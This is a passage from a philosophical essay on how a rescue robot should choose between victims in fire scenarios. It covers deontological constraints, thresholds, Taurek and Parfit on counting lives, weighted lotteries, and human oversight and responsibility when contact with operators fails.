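Foot allowed an exception for cases like this. In one version of the cave example, water is rising and the man in the exit will drown with everyone behind him. She thought it reasonable for the cavers to use the dynamite, because he will die either way and the others can be saved. Her view would therefore allow the robot to flood Room A if the person there were certain to die anyway. Other defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing reach the same result by distinguishing causing a death from hastening one. The Stanford Encyclopedia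 of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) gives the example of a rescuer who cuts the rope to someone about to fall to their death and drag the rescuer down too.

Double effect may already have permitted flooding, and the person's low chance of surviving makes the harm easier to justify. Thomson's distinction still counts against flooding, because the gas is a new threat however poor the person's prospects. Applied strictly, the distinction would require the robot to leave five people to a fire to avoid killing one who would almost certainly die in it. Defenders of the distinction would do better to accept the exception for hastening a death.

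"They would have died anyway" is still generally a poor excuse. Howard-Snyder describes an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death when a colleague would have done the same in his place. The officer is no less guilty because his colleague was willing. His crime also saves nobody, whereas the cavers' dynamite saves everyone trapped behind the man.

The person in A also has a 5% chance of surviving without the gas. In a hundred emergencies like this one, the gas would save about 280 people in B and kill about five people in A who would otherwise have lived. Foot recalls the sailors Dudley and Stephens, who killed and ate their cabin boy when adrift without food and were rescued not long afterwards. A deontologist who thinks a 5% chance of survival is too small to protect the person in A has to consider whether 20% is also too small.

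### Killing one to prevent several killings

In another version of the Fire case, an arsonist lit the fire to murder the people in Room B. The robot would kill one person by flooding Room A, but it would prevent 2.8 murders on average. If killing is so bad that the robot must not do it even once, it seems odd to forbid it when forbidding it leads to more killing overall. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology.

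Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what each agent may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of preventing rights violations. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize violations. If rights are side constraints, the robot's instruction is "do not kill the innocent", which it can follow completely whatever anyone else does.

On one explanation, each agent has a special responsibility for its own actions, much as parents have duties to their own children that other people don't share. But a constraint also forbids an agent from killing once to avoid having killed more often. In another of Thomson's cases, a surgeon has carelessly given five patients a drug that ruined their organs, and if they die, he will have killed them. Thomson thinks he still may not cut up a healthy young man to save them, even though he would have killed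 one person instead of five. By the same reasoning, a robot that had accidentally started the fire in B would not be permitted to kill the person in A to save the people in B.

Critics call it narcissistic to avoid doing wrong oneself while the world gets worse. This criticism is especially damaging for robots because they have no conscience to protect, so the constraint on a robot needs to be based on the rights of the person in A.

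That raises another difficulty, because the people in B have the same right not to be murdered. Some deontologists answer that wrongs to different people do not add up, since nobody suffers the total. But if wrongs do not add up, harms presumably don't either, and then there is no reason to turn a trolley from five people towards one, or to save four people rather than one.

Quinn's argument suggests a better answer to the paradox. If anyone may kill a person whenever this would prevent more killings, then nobody's refusal to be killed counts for much, including the refusals of the people in B. The four would be safer, but all five would have less authority over their own lives. Someone facing the fire might gladly give up that authority to be safer, so this answer weakens the paradox without resolving it.

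Foot raises a further problem with the permission to kill, although she does not think it settles the matter. Suppose a murderer who always keeps his promises threatens to kill two people unless you kill one. If you should always minimise killings, he can make it your duty to kill for him. Someone who wanted the person in A dead could similarly exploit a robot that would gas one person to save four, by lighting a fire in B.

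### Thresholds

An absolute constraint would forbid the robot from flooding Room A even if a thousand people were in Room B. Many deontologists find that too much to accept. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes threshold constraints, which forbid a kind of action only up to a certain threshold. Foot left room for such a threshold. She did not claim that we may never kill one person to help others, and she said that what we would do if a great many people were involved was another matter.

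For a robot, the threshold can be a number *T*. If Room B holds *n* people who each have a probability *p* of dying, flooding prevents *n* × *p* − 1 deaths on balance. The robot floods only if

*n* × *p* − 1 ≥ *T*

When *T* is 0, this is the maximising rule, except in how it handles ties. When *T* is infinite, it is an absolute constraint. If *T* is 20 and *p* is 0.7, the robot floods when there are 30 people in B, because 0.7 × 30 − 1 = 20. With 29 people, flooding would prevent 19.3 deaths on balance, so the robot leaves the gas off. The balance in the original Fire case is 1.8, far below the threshold.

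The obvious objection is that the value of *T* is arbitrary. It is hard to see how one more person in B could make a forbidden killing permissible, or why *T* should be 20 instead of 15. The maximising rule also has a sharp cut-off, but there is a reason for its position, which is that expected deaths are equal there.

A common reply is that many reasonable boundaries are vague. Nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, but a thousand grains heaped together are enough and two are not. This reply works better for people than for robots, because a person can leave the threshold vague and judge each case as it comes, while a designer has to enter a number. Still, legislators set speed limits without believing that only one number is correct. A designer could reasonably reject thresholds of 2 and 1,000,000, but would then have to choose somewhat arbitrarily from the numbers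 in between.

The more serious objection is that it seems inconsistent to say that the person in A has a right that does not depend on adding up benefits to others, but that a large enough benefit defeats it. But a strong right need not be unlimited. Quinn thought that a person's say must be able to override the greater needs of others, which leaves open how great those needs may be. A person whose refusal prevails against ten lives has real authority, even if the refusal would not prevail against a thousand. Thomson's account also suggests that a permissible killing can still wrong the victim, which a heavier penalty in the maximising formula would not capture.

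Thresholds can also reflect the differences between the principles. Quinn's version of double effect permits a plan that uses the victim if the benefit is large enough, but it requires a larger benefit than when the victim dies as a side effect. A designer could set the highest threshold for using someone's body, a lower one for creating a new threat and the lowest for redirecting a threat. This follows many people's judgements more closely, but it requires three debatable numbers instead of one.

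### Constraints first, then numbers

Many deontologists hold a combined view, on which the robot first rules out every forbidden option and then chooses the remaining option with the fewest expected deaths. In the Rescue case it therefore goes to Room B. In the Fire case it rules out the gas, at least below the threshold, and looks for the best remaining option.

Suppose the robot could also spray water at the door of Room B, which would reduce the chance of dying from 0.7 to 0.5 for each of the four people inside without endangering the person in A. The expected number of deaths would then be 4 × 0.5 = 2, compared with 2.8 if the robot did nothing and 1 if it released the gas. Under the combined view, the robot sprays the door. Keeping to the constraint now results in one more expected death than releasing the gas, instead of 1.8 more, and a better hose or a faster evacuation would reduce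 the difference further.

Foot's two essays come close to this position. She thought we should rescue the larger group when we are only choosing whom to help, but that we generally may not kill someone to help others. The combined view also avoids the worst results of simply telling a robot not to cause harm, because the robot must still use every permitted means of saving people.

The case for limits depends on defining carefully what they forbid. Breaking down a door might bring a ceiling down on somebody, so a ban on every action with some chance of killing would leave a rescue robot able to do almost nothing. The designer has to decide how much risk is too much. Deontologists also disagree about whether a rescuer must save the larger number. Elizabeth Anscombe, in a reply published alongside Philippa Foot's 1967 essay, denied that a rescuer who saves one person instead of several has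 done anything wrong.

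## Whom to rescue when not everyone can be saved

In the Rescue case the robot kills nobody, so the constraint against killing allows it to go to either room. Most people would send it to Room B, but Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* that the number of people in each room is no reason to prefer one to the other.

Taurek worked with Foot's example of the scarce drug, which can save either one patient or five. Applied to the Rescue case, his argument has five steps:

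1. Each of the five people would lose something terrible by dying.
2. A person's death is no greater a loss to them because other people die too.
3. Nobody suffers the four deaths in Room B together, so nobody there stands to lose more than the person in Room A.
4. A rescuer who cares equally about all five therefore has no reason to favour B.
5. Giving everyone the same chance of survival shows equal concern, and tossing a coin between the rooms gives each person a chance of 1/2.

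Taurek said that he would toss a coin in many such cases, which is weaker than saying that everyone must. He would do so even with fifty people on one side and one on the other. If he were saving valuable objects instead of people, he would save as many as he could, because five objects of equal value would be worth five times as much to him as one. He thought people were different. He cared about someone losing an arm because that person would miss it, and when five people each lose an arm, no single person suffers the loss of five.

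Taurek also argued that if the lone person, whom he called David, owned the drug, he could use it to save himself without wronging any of the others. He concluded that another person who owned the drug could give it to David. This reasoning led him to accept that a bystander may save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, since he thought the first stranger would be permitted to save his own arm.

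### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered that David may put his own life first because it is his own. A stranger choosing between David and the others has no such reason. Parfit called permissions like David's agent-relative, meaning they depend on who is acting. A rescue robot is always in the stranger's position, since it has no friends in either room and gives up nothing by choosing one over the other.

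Parfit defended adding up losses by starting with a single life. Someone might judge that having fifty minor headaches would be worse than having one migraine because it would involve more suffering in total. If fifty people have one headache each, he argued, the total is about as large and "total" means the same thing. No one feels all fifty headaches at once, but that is also true when one person has them over a year.

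Taurek could accept that there is a total loss but deny that it matters morally, because no one lives through the total unless all the losses fall within one life. But that seems to imply that a fire that kills everyone in a building is no worse than one that kills a single tenant, which is much harder to believe than the claim that losses add up.

Parfit agreed that tossing a coin has some value. If a rescuer can save either of two people, a toss gives both a chance and nothing is lost. If the choice is between one person's life and another's arm, a toss would still give the second person a chance, but Parfit thought the risk to the first person's life mattered more. He likewise thought the risk to five people's lives mattered more than giving one person a chance of rescue. He argued that more people "count for more" because "each counts for one", so saving the five does not show unequal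 concern.

### Breaking the tie

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify going to Room B without adding up people's losses. Scanlon defends contractualism, the view that moral principles must be ones no individual could reasonably reject. On this view, only individuals can object to a principle, so a group cannot combine its members' complaints into a larger one.

Suppose there is one person in each room, and the robot is about to toss a coin when it discovers a second person in B. If it tosses the coin anyway, it does what it would have done without her, and she can complain that her life made no difference to the decision. Kamm and Scanlon conclude that her claim should break the tie in favour of B. If there are four people in B, one person's claim balances the claim of the person in A, and the other three claims have nothing to balance them.

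Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that this reintroduces aggregation. Compared with the person in A, the newcomer produces only a tie. Her claim breaks the tie only when combined with the claim of the person beside her, so the deciding complaint belongs to the pair. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and Two Moral Methods*, responded by distinguishing ways of comparing people in pairs. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon as saying that he had been "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem.

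Otsuka doesn't side with Taurek either. *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* describes a rescuer with three pills and four people who have lost the use of all their limbs. Three of them would each regain the use of both arms from one pill and gain nothing from more. The fourth would regain the use of one limb with each pill she takes.

Suppose a rescuer refuses to add up different people's claims and instead compares people one at a time. This rescuer should move a pill from Dana to one of the others whenever possible, because it would restore two of that person's limbs but only one of Dana's. Repeating this step leads from giving Dana all three pills to giving her none. But all three pills together would restore three of Dana's limbs, which is more than anyone else could gain, so comparing people one at a time also favours giving her all the pills over giving her none. The rescuer's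 preferences are therefore circular, and the rescuer cannot settle on an option.

Taurek can avoid the circle because he denies that a rescuer must prevent the larger of two people's losses, but that also means a bystander may save one person's arm instead of another's life. *Don't Count on Taurek* offers a revised argument intended to show that Taurek's own view leads to inconsistent choices.

Deontologists who want the robot to go to B would do better to admit that they are adding up lives. The ban on killing limits what the robot may do to the person in A for the sake of others, but it is consistent with four deaths being worse than one.

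### Lotteries between the rooms

A weighted lottery gives the larger group a better chance of rescue but still gives the smaller group some chance. *The individualist lottery* (Timmermann, 2004) defends a version in which each person has one ticket. The robot draws one of the five names and goes to that person's room. If the person is in B, the robot also saves the other three people there, since doing so leaves nobody worse off. *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases* (Saunders, 2009) supports weighted lotteries as a way to be fair to the smaller group while still giving some weight to saving more people.

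The average number of survivors under each procedure is easy to work out:

- Always go to B: 4 survivors.
- Toss a coin: (1/2 × 4) + (1/2 × 1) = 2.5 survivors.
- Hold a weighted lottery: (4/5 × 4) + (1/5 × 1) = 3.4 survivors.

| Procedure | Chance for the person in A | Chance for each person in B | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to B | 0 | 1 | Parfit, Kamm, Scanlon |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Taurek |
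| Weighted lottery | 1/5 | 4/5 | Timmermann, Saunders |

On average, the coin toss saves 1.5 fewer lives than always going to B, and the weighted lottery saves 0.6 fewer. With fifty people in B, the difference would be 24.5 lives for the coin toss but still slightly less than one for the weighted lottery, because the lone person's chance of winning shrinks as the other group grows. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, allows that a coin toss may be right when the two groups are close enough in size. A coin toss between groups of 100 and 101 saves only half a life fewer on average than choosing the larger group, but groups of one and four are not close in size.

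Saunders argues that Kamm and Scanlon's complaint that an extra person's presence makes no difference supports weighted lotteries better than it supports saving the larger group. With one person in room A, each person added to room B raises B's chance in the lottery, from 1/2 with one person to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 with two, three and four. If the robot always goes to the larger group, the third and fourth people in B don't affect its decision. With four people in B, a second person in A wouldn't affect it either, but would raise A's chance in the lottery from 1/5 to 1/3.

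Saunders was also defending weighted lotteries against Hirose (2007), whose *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* had argued that rescuers should distribute the good of being saved, not chances of it. Hirose also questioned how the people in B get a chance of 4/5. If each person had only their own 1/5, the robot would go to A one time in five, to B one time in five, and nowhere the rest of the time. Raising everyone's chance equally, as far as possible, would mean tossing Taurek's coin. The people in B reach 4/5 only by sharing their tickets. But if people may share tickets, the robot could instead draw the name of someone to leave behind. Four times out of five it would draw a name from B, abandon everyone there and save the one person in A.

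Saunders answers with a lottery in which the robot draws names to leave behind, one at a time, until it can save everyone who remains. In the Rescue case, the person in A is saved only if their name would come out last, so the chances are again 1/5 for A and 4/5 for B. If the robot goes to B, it also saves the people there whose names were already drawn, since abandoning them would be senseless. This answers the worry about drawing names to leave behind, but saving those already drawn still relies on the idea that saving more people is better when nobody else loses by it.

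Weighted lotteries also have critics who care more about equal treatment than about numbers. Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, argues that they fail to treat each person with equal respect. Huseby (2011), in *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?*, concludes that non-consequentialists who must use chance should toss a coin. Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka, in *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, defend weighted lotteries as balancing two kinds of fairness, one of which depends on the numbers involved.

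### When luck has already chosen the rooms

Scanlon saw no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding a lottery. Saunders points out that reshuffling implies an earlier shuffle. In his example, a ship breaks up and four of the five people aboard reach a lifeboat. If, before the ship broke up, each person was equally likely to be the one left in the water, a rule of saving the larger group gave everyone an 80% chance of rescue. A weighted lottery would have given everyone 68%, and a coin toss 50%, so all five had reason to prefer the rule.

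Now suppose the lone person is a fisherman who always goes to sea by himself, while the four are day trippers who always go together. He knows in advance that the rule will leave him behind whenever both parties are in trouble. A caretaker who works alone in the basement of an office block is in a similar position. Saunders thinks the case for a lottery is stronger here, but adds that the fisherman may benefit from the same rule on land, for example if he is in the larger group in a burning building.

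In a related example of Taurek's, a volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a few in the south, and a Coast Guard captain has the only ship. Taurek conceded that the captain may have a duty to sail north without tossing a coin, because the ship does not belong to him and people who didn't know where they would be in an eruption could all agree to a policy of saving the most, which would give each of them the best chance. A fire service's robot is much more like the Coast Guard ship than like a private supply of a drug, so Taurek's view often allows the robot to go straight to B.

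He made an exception for an island where the same few people always live in the south. He argued that they would have no more reason to accept the policy as equal treatment than workers with low IQs would have to accept priority for people with IQs over 120. If they pay the same as everyone else for the ship, they get less for their money. Parfit replied that this complaint would also support tossing a coin between the lives of five people and David's umbrella, if David had paid his share of the rescue service. Parfit thought the five should pay David's share instead. A second exit or a better sprinkler would be worth more to the caretaker in the basement than a one-in-five chance in a lottery.

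### Promises, age, fault and nearness

Philosophers usually design rescue cases to exclude other reasons for choosing one person over another. Bradley, for example, specifies that the people in danger are strangers, that none deserves life more than the others, and that none is responsible for the danger. These conditions may not all hold in a real emergency.

A promise creates a duty. Taurek thought that if five people had contracted with him for the drug, his preference for a friend would not release him from that duty. Suppose the robot has told the person in A through a loudspeaker that it is coming, and they have stayed instead of climbing out of a window. The promise is the fire service's, but that person has relied on it and has a claim that the others lack. If there were one person in each room, this claim should decide whom the robot rescues. It is much less clear that the claim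 outweighs three extra deaths, since the service also has duties to the people in B. A robot can take promises into account reliably because it can keep an exact record of its messages. It would be better still for the designer to have the robot say that it has found someone and give them advice, without promising a rescue it may have to abandon.

The best defence of giving priority to a child is fairness. Parfit argued that, in deciding whom to help, we should ask whose life as a whole would have gone worst. He was writing about pain, but the same reasoning suggests that someone who dies at eight has usually lost more than someone who dies at sixty. This differs from counting the years each has left. If an illness leaves the child two years to live and the adult can expect twenty-five, a robot that maximises life-years saves the adult, while someone concerned with whole lives may still favour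 the child. Giving children priority because they appeal to rescuers, or because of a dislike of old people, would be prejudice. A robot might tell a small child from an adult by height or voice, but it could mistake a short or crouching adult for a child, and it cannot reliably tell a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old.

Designers should not have robots consider fault when choosing whom to rescue, even if the public would prefer to save the innocent first. A robot cannot establish fault during a fire, so it would be acting on suspicion. The Nerpa investigators had years to establish fault and still failed to convince two juries. It can seem fair that someone who recklessly started a fire should bear the risk before people who did nothing, and this is most plausible when a known arsonist and one innocent person are in equal danger. It is less plausible when the cause was a forgotten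 pan, because many people forget pans and few of them start a fatal fire. Leaving someone to die would also be a far harsher penalty than most courts would impose for carelessness.

Being nearest gives nobody a stronger moral claim. Distance matters when it affects how quickly the robot can arrive or how many people it can reach, but the maximising rule already accounts for this. When people are equally reachable, choosing the nearest makes the choice depend on the robot's starting point. That starting point may be random, but it may also favour whoever works beside the charging station. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, argues that suspicion of bias in a "natural" lottery like this can be a reason to hold an artificial one. A robot can measure straight-line distance easily, but rubble may make the nearer person harder to reach.

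### A robot that draws lots

A firefighter in a burning building has no time to draw lots, and if she tries to pick at random she may favour whoever is shouting loudest. A robot can make a random draw in a fraction of a second. It can also record how many people it detected, the chance it gave each room and the result, so investigators could later check whether it used the published procedure.

A single recorded result is little evidence that the lottery was fair, since a rigged lottery could also send the robot to A. If the software could repeat the draw until a particular result came up and save only the last attempt, the log would still look fair. The designer should therefore fix the procedure in advance and have the robot store every draw where nobody can alter it.

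These abilities remove practical objections to lotteries, but lotteries still save fewer people. Over a thousand emergencies like the Rescue case, robots that always went to B would save 4,000 people, robots using a weighted lottery about 3,400, and robots tossing coins about 2,500. A single rescuer might toss a coin once in a lifetime, but a designer who installs the same rule in many robots can expect results close to these averages. A robot can also record that it counted the people and went to the larger group, so lotteries are no more transparent.

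The public may not accept a lottery even if the robot runs it perfectly. Saunders notes the considerable outcry when the English city of Brighton and Hove used one to allocate school places. With a weighted lottery in the Rescue case, the robot would go to the one person instead of the four in, on average, one of every five such emergencies. The families of the four who died would then learn that the robot could have saved their relatives but went to someone else because of a random number.

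When the groups are equal in size, the robot should use a lottery. Parfit and Taurek both favour a coin toss between two people with equal claims, and it saves as many people as any other way of choosing between them. A designer has to include the draw deliberately, because a program comparing two equal scores will often just take the option it evaluated first. If the program always listed the rooms in the same order, it would choose the people in the first room in every tie.

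## The case for leaving the choice to people

Defenders of the maximising rule, of constraints and of lotteries all expect a designer to choose a procedure and a robot to carry it out. Some philosophers would instead let a robot search a building, carry a hose and report what it finds, but have a person decide whether to flood Room A or which room to enter. They argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, that a machine cannot answer for a death, and that a robot can be useful without making such choices. Much of this literature is about weapons, so some of the arguments need adjusting for rescue robots.

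### Judgement and rules

The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a programmed machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could write that judgement down as a complete set of rules, which they think is impossible. John Danaher, a legal scholar, sets out their reasoning on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015). The three philosophers draw on John McDowell, who wrote that "the best generalizations about how one should behave hold only for the most part". McDowell thought that any moral code, however carefully drafted, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Jonathan Dancy holds that general principles play no part in moral judgement, which always responds to the details of the case. A more moderate view is that principles are useful, but only to someone who already has the judgement to apply them.

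A ban on killing does not clearly settle any of these five small variations on the Fire case, even with exceptions for consent and for someone who is certain to die anyway.

| Change to the Fire case | What the designer now has to decide |
|---|---|
| The gas would leave the person in A alive but with severe brain damage. | Whether the ban covers injuries, and how serious they must be |
| The person in A is a firefighter who went in to help the four. | Whether someone who accepts the risk of fire also accepts the risk of the gas |
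| Three of the people in B shout that nobody should die for them, and the fourth begs for help. | Whether people can refuse a rescue, and what happens when they disagree |
| Someone has released the gas by mistake, and the robot can still close the valve. | Whether leaving the valve open counts as killing or as letting die |
| There is breathing apparatus in Room A, but the person may not know how to use it. | How long the robot should spend explaining it while the fire grows |

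A designer who thought of these changes could write five more rules. But several changes could occur together, and five features that may each be present or absent give 2⁵ = 32 versions of the case, while ten give 1,024. The designer could avoid listing every combination if each feature always had the same weight, but McDowell's and Dancy's arguments suggest that the weights vary from case to case. For instance, the firefighter's willingness to take risks for the four seems to matter less once the four have asked that nobody die for them.

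A utilitarian can reject the whole argument, because the maximising rule gives an answer in all five versions once the designer supplies the probabilities and the value of each outcome. A utilitarian also has no reason to agree with critics who say that some of these answers are wrong. The argument is a bigger problem for a designer who accepts constraints and has to list their exceptions.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

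In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz describes how engineers might try to fix a robot's rules one at a time. They could start by blocking a morally impermissible action. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be impermissible, so they forbid inaction too. Next they tell it to choose the best permissible action, but sometimes no action is permissible. If the robot then picks the action with the highest score, that score may leave out what matters morally. For example, it might call for help and wait instead of carrying a badly wounded person to hospital, because carrying them would use too much energy.

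Scheutz thinks designers cannot avoid this problem by imagining more cases, because new objects and events keep appearing. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives*, add that robots will inevitably face situations in which neither acting nor holding back can prevent harm. They describe an autonomous car whose sensors cannot detect a pedestrian behind a parked truck until it is too late to stop. Even without weapons, the car may kill someone whether it brakes or swerves.

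Scheutz concludes that robots need to reason explicitly about moral principles, which is nearly the opposite of what Purves, Jenkins and Strawser conclude. Unforeseen cases are a reason to distrust a fixed list of rules, but a person may not be available to decide when they arise.

On Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher also doubts that a robot needs a written code. A program can learn from a large set of examples instead, and the Griffith firefighting robots also learned some of their behaviour. This is a good objection to the claim that machines can only follow written rules. It does not solve the designer's problem, because a robot that learns its own rules is harder to predict in a fire unlike any it trained on.

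Danaher's other objection is that a machine without moral judgement might still make fewer mistakes than a person. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that a machine might make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out a decision, which they distinguish from mistakes of moral judgement. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who chooses the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. At those rates, a human rescuer would make 200 wrong choices in a thousand emergencies and a robot would make 50. If a robot had such an advantage, its inability to exercise moral judgement would be a weak reason for preferring the human and accepting 150 more mistakes.

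### Acting for reasons and answering for a death

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that in war one must do what morality requires and do it for the right reasons. A firefighter who goes to Room B because she dislikes the person in Room A saves the same four people as a colleague who goes because four lives are at stake, but most of us would think worse of her. A robot has neither motive. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that a machine could behave just as a virtuous person would without acting for the same reasons.

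A functionalist would answer that being a moral agent just means behaving like one. *Moral zombies* replies that engineers may never build algorithms that match human moral agents in every respect. Even if they cannot, motives matter more when we judge a rescuer's character than when we choose equipment. Nobody objects that a sprinkler acts without reasons. But a sprinkler does not select someone to die, so the lack of moral reasons is more disturbing when a robot floods Room A.

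The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in a similar situation. Unlike a robot, an operator who orders the gas has to live with having given that order.

An earlier paper by Sparrow (2007), *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. He thinks we owe it to the dead that somebody can answer for the decision to kill them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why it happened. The family of the person in Room A would have at least as strong a claim, since that person was nobody's enemy. Sparrow considers three candidates:

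- The programmers may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, they can no more control what it does than parents can control their grown-up children.
- The commander accepts a risk by using the machine, as with artillery shells that may land off target. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices.
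- The machine cannot be responsible unless we can punish it, and punishment requires that it be able to suffer.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but who are not responsible for what they do. He concludes that using the machines would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

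The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will sometimes make mistakes and should therefore be able to respond to human blame. A robot that corrected itself when people blamed it would be safer, but this would be little comfort to a family who wanted someone to answer for a death.

Sparrow's argument depends on the machine doing something that nobody chose or could predict. If a designer programs the maximising rule and the robot floods Room A as intended, the people who wrote and adopted the rule decided that a robot should kill in such cases. His argument is therefore stronger against robots that learn their own rules than against robots that follow a published one.

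### Safe robots without a moral role

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that a machine can work where lives are at stake without being asked to make moral decisions. Their examples include Corti, a program that analyzes emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and passes the result to the operator, who decides what to do. They also mention therapy dogs, which need training to be safe around frail people but do not need to reason about ethics.

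Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply to Scheutz that if a machine needed moral reasoning whenever it could cause harm, kettles and fridges would need it too. Engineers have instead relied on safety features, such as the sensor that stops a lift door closing on someone, and on limits to where people use dangerous machines. The two would do the same with robots, and they call for a moratorium on selling any that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

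This works well for the Fire case. The designer can give the robot no control over the gas, so that only a person can release it, and the robot can still report how many people are in each room. The Rescue case is harder, because the robot has to go to one room first if it is to help anyone. While an operator is choosing the room, the robot has no moral role. Once contact fails, the robot's route determines who lives, even if its designer thinks of route-finding as only navigation. The designer could avoid this by keeping robots out of places with unreliable contact, but contact is often unreliable in burning basements and collapsed buildings, where a robot could spare a firefighter the most danger.

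### When nobody can answer

Scheutz describes a care robot in a patient's home that has orders to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. The patient is in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller that would do no harm, but the wireless connection is down. The robot must either disobey its orders or leave the patient in pain. Sparrow expects military robots to lose contact too, and expects some decisions to become too fast for people to make.

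Suppose the gas will work only if the robot releases it within 20 seconds, and the operator needs 30 seconds to understand the situation. Waiting for her answer then has the same result as doing nothing. A designer who programs the robot to wait has chosen that result, even if they never thought about it.

Four possible defaults lead to different numbers of expected deaths.

| Default when no operator can answer | Fire case | Rescue case |
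|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2.8 | 5 |
| Continue the assigned task | 1 or 2.8, depending on the task | 1, 4 or 5, depending on the task |
| Follow the maximising rule | 1 | 1 |
| Never harm | 2.8 | 1, 4 or 5 |

Stopping makes sense for a factory robot because the robot itself is usually the main danger to the people nearby, but in a burning building the fire keeps spreading after the robot stops.

An advantage of having the robot continue its assigned task is that a person chose that task. But if the operator sent the robot towards Room A before she knew about the four people in Room B, she never chose between the rooms. Under the same rule, a robot ordered to map the corridor would keep mapping it while all five people died.

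The maximising rule has the best figures, but it has the robot kill the person in A when nobody can approve or prevent it. People who want humans to make such decisions object to that most.

In the Rescue case, the instruction "never harm" doesn't require the robot to go to either room, even though it sounds like the safest instruction. If harming someone means causing the harm, the robot can obey by going to either room or by standing still. If it also means failing to prevent harm, every option breaks the instruction.

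People who want a human to make the decision should prefer a combination of these defaults. When the robot cannot contact a person for a decision, it should release the gas only if someone has already ordered that in this emergency. It should follow its last order as long as the facts behind that order have not changed. Otherwise, it should go where it can rescue the most people. If there was no earlier order, these defaults lead to 2.8 expected deaths in the Fire case and one death in the Rescue case.

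Compared with flooding, this default leads to 1.8 more expected deaths each time contact fails in the Fire case. If contact failed in 100 of 1,000 such fires, that would be 180 more expected deaths. Someone who thinks flooding is right will find that unacceptable, so the disagreement is again about whether the robot may kill one person to save others.

The robot could also ask for instructions before it goes in. Because contact may fail, an operator who knows the building could decide beforehand what the robot should do if it finds people in both rooms. She would still be deciding in advance, but with far more information than a designer had years earlier.

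### Responsibility and human approval

When a robot follows its default correctly, the fire service should bear most of the responsibility, because it adopted the default and chose where to use the robot. The designer is responsible for making the default work as described and for telling the service about its known limits. The operator is responsible for her orders and for any decision she had the time and information to change, but it would be unfair to blame her for what the robot did after contact failed. Criminal liability may be narrower. Human Rights Watch (2015) warned that commanders, programmers and manufacturers of fully autonomous weapons would mostly escape it, because they would rarely have intended the machine's wrongful acts.

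A responsibility gap remains if a carefully tested robot learns to do something that nobody could have predicted. Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that such a gap is sometimes welcome, because some choices involve moral demands that nobody can balance perfectly, and responsibility for those choices is a heavy burden. An operator might well be relieved not to have to choose who dies in the Fire case, but her relief would not give the victim's family an explanation.

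The fire service could instead accept responsibility for deaths in advance, even when it is not at fault. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* recommends something similar in medicine and quotes Danaher's description of people who "do not pass the buck to someone else". The service could name an official who would explain any death to the family and arrange compensation, even if nobody deserved punishment. This would meet much of Sparrow's demand that somebody answer for the death.

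Requiring an operator to approve every fatal decision does not always give that person control. Sparrow points out that a pilot may have the final say over an attack while relying on a computer to identify the target. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants in a simulation had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians. They reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though its disagreement was random.

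People may be more sceptical of a robot's moral advice. In a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, participants often questioned whether a machine understood morality, and none of those the robot advised mentioned following it blindly. This is limited evidence of independence, because people may not notice or admit how much a machine has influenced them. The two studies also tested different things, and an operator could distrust a robot's opinion about killing but still accept its count of the people in each room.

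In the Fire case, that could determine the operator's decision. If the robot reports that each person in B has a 0.7 chance of dying, an operator who wants the fewest deaths will release the gas. But if the true chance is 0.2, the expected number of deaths without the gas was only 0.8, and she has killed the person in A because of a bad estimate.

An operator has real control only if she can check the main evidence, has time to think about it and can refuse without justifying herself to the machine's owners. She also needs practice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins warn that people who hand moral decisions to machines may lose some of their skill at making them, and an operator who has approved a hundred routine requests may be badly prepared to refuse the next one. If the machine releases the gas unless she objects within five seconds, her failure to object hardly counts as approval. A service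 that wants a person to decide should keep the gas off until she orders its release.

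## Whether a rule fixed in advance changes the moral question

A firefighter who finds one person in Room A and four in Room B has seconds to decide, and she can see or hear the people involved. A robot's designer decides months or years earlier, without knowing who will be in either room. This could make a rule of saving the most people easier to justify, because everyone may expect to gain from it before they know where they will be, but it could also make the rule harder to justify, because a planned killing seems worse than one in the confusion of a fire.

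### The argument from prior risk

Suppose five people work in a building, and when a fire starts each is equally likely to be in any of the five places in the Fire case. Each person's risk of death then depends on the rule:

- Always flood Room A: 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
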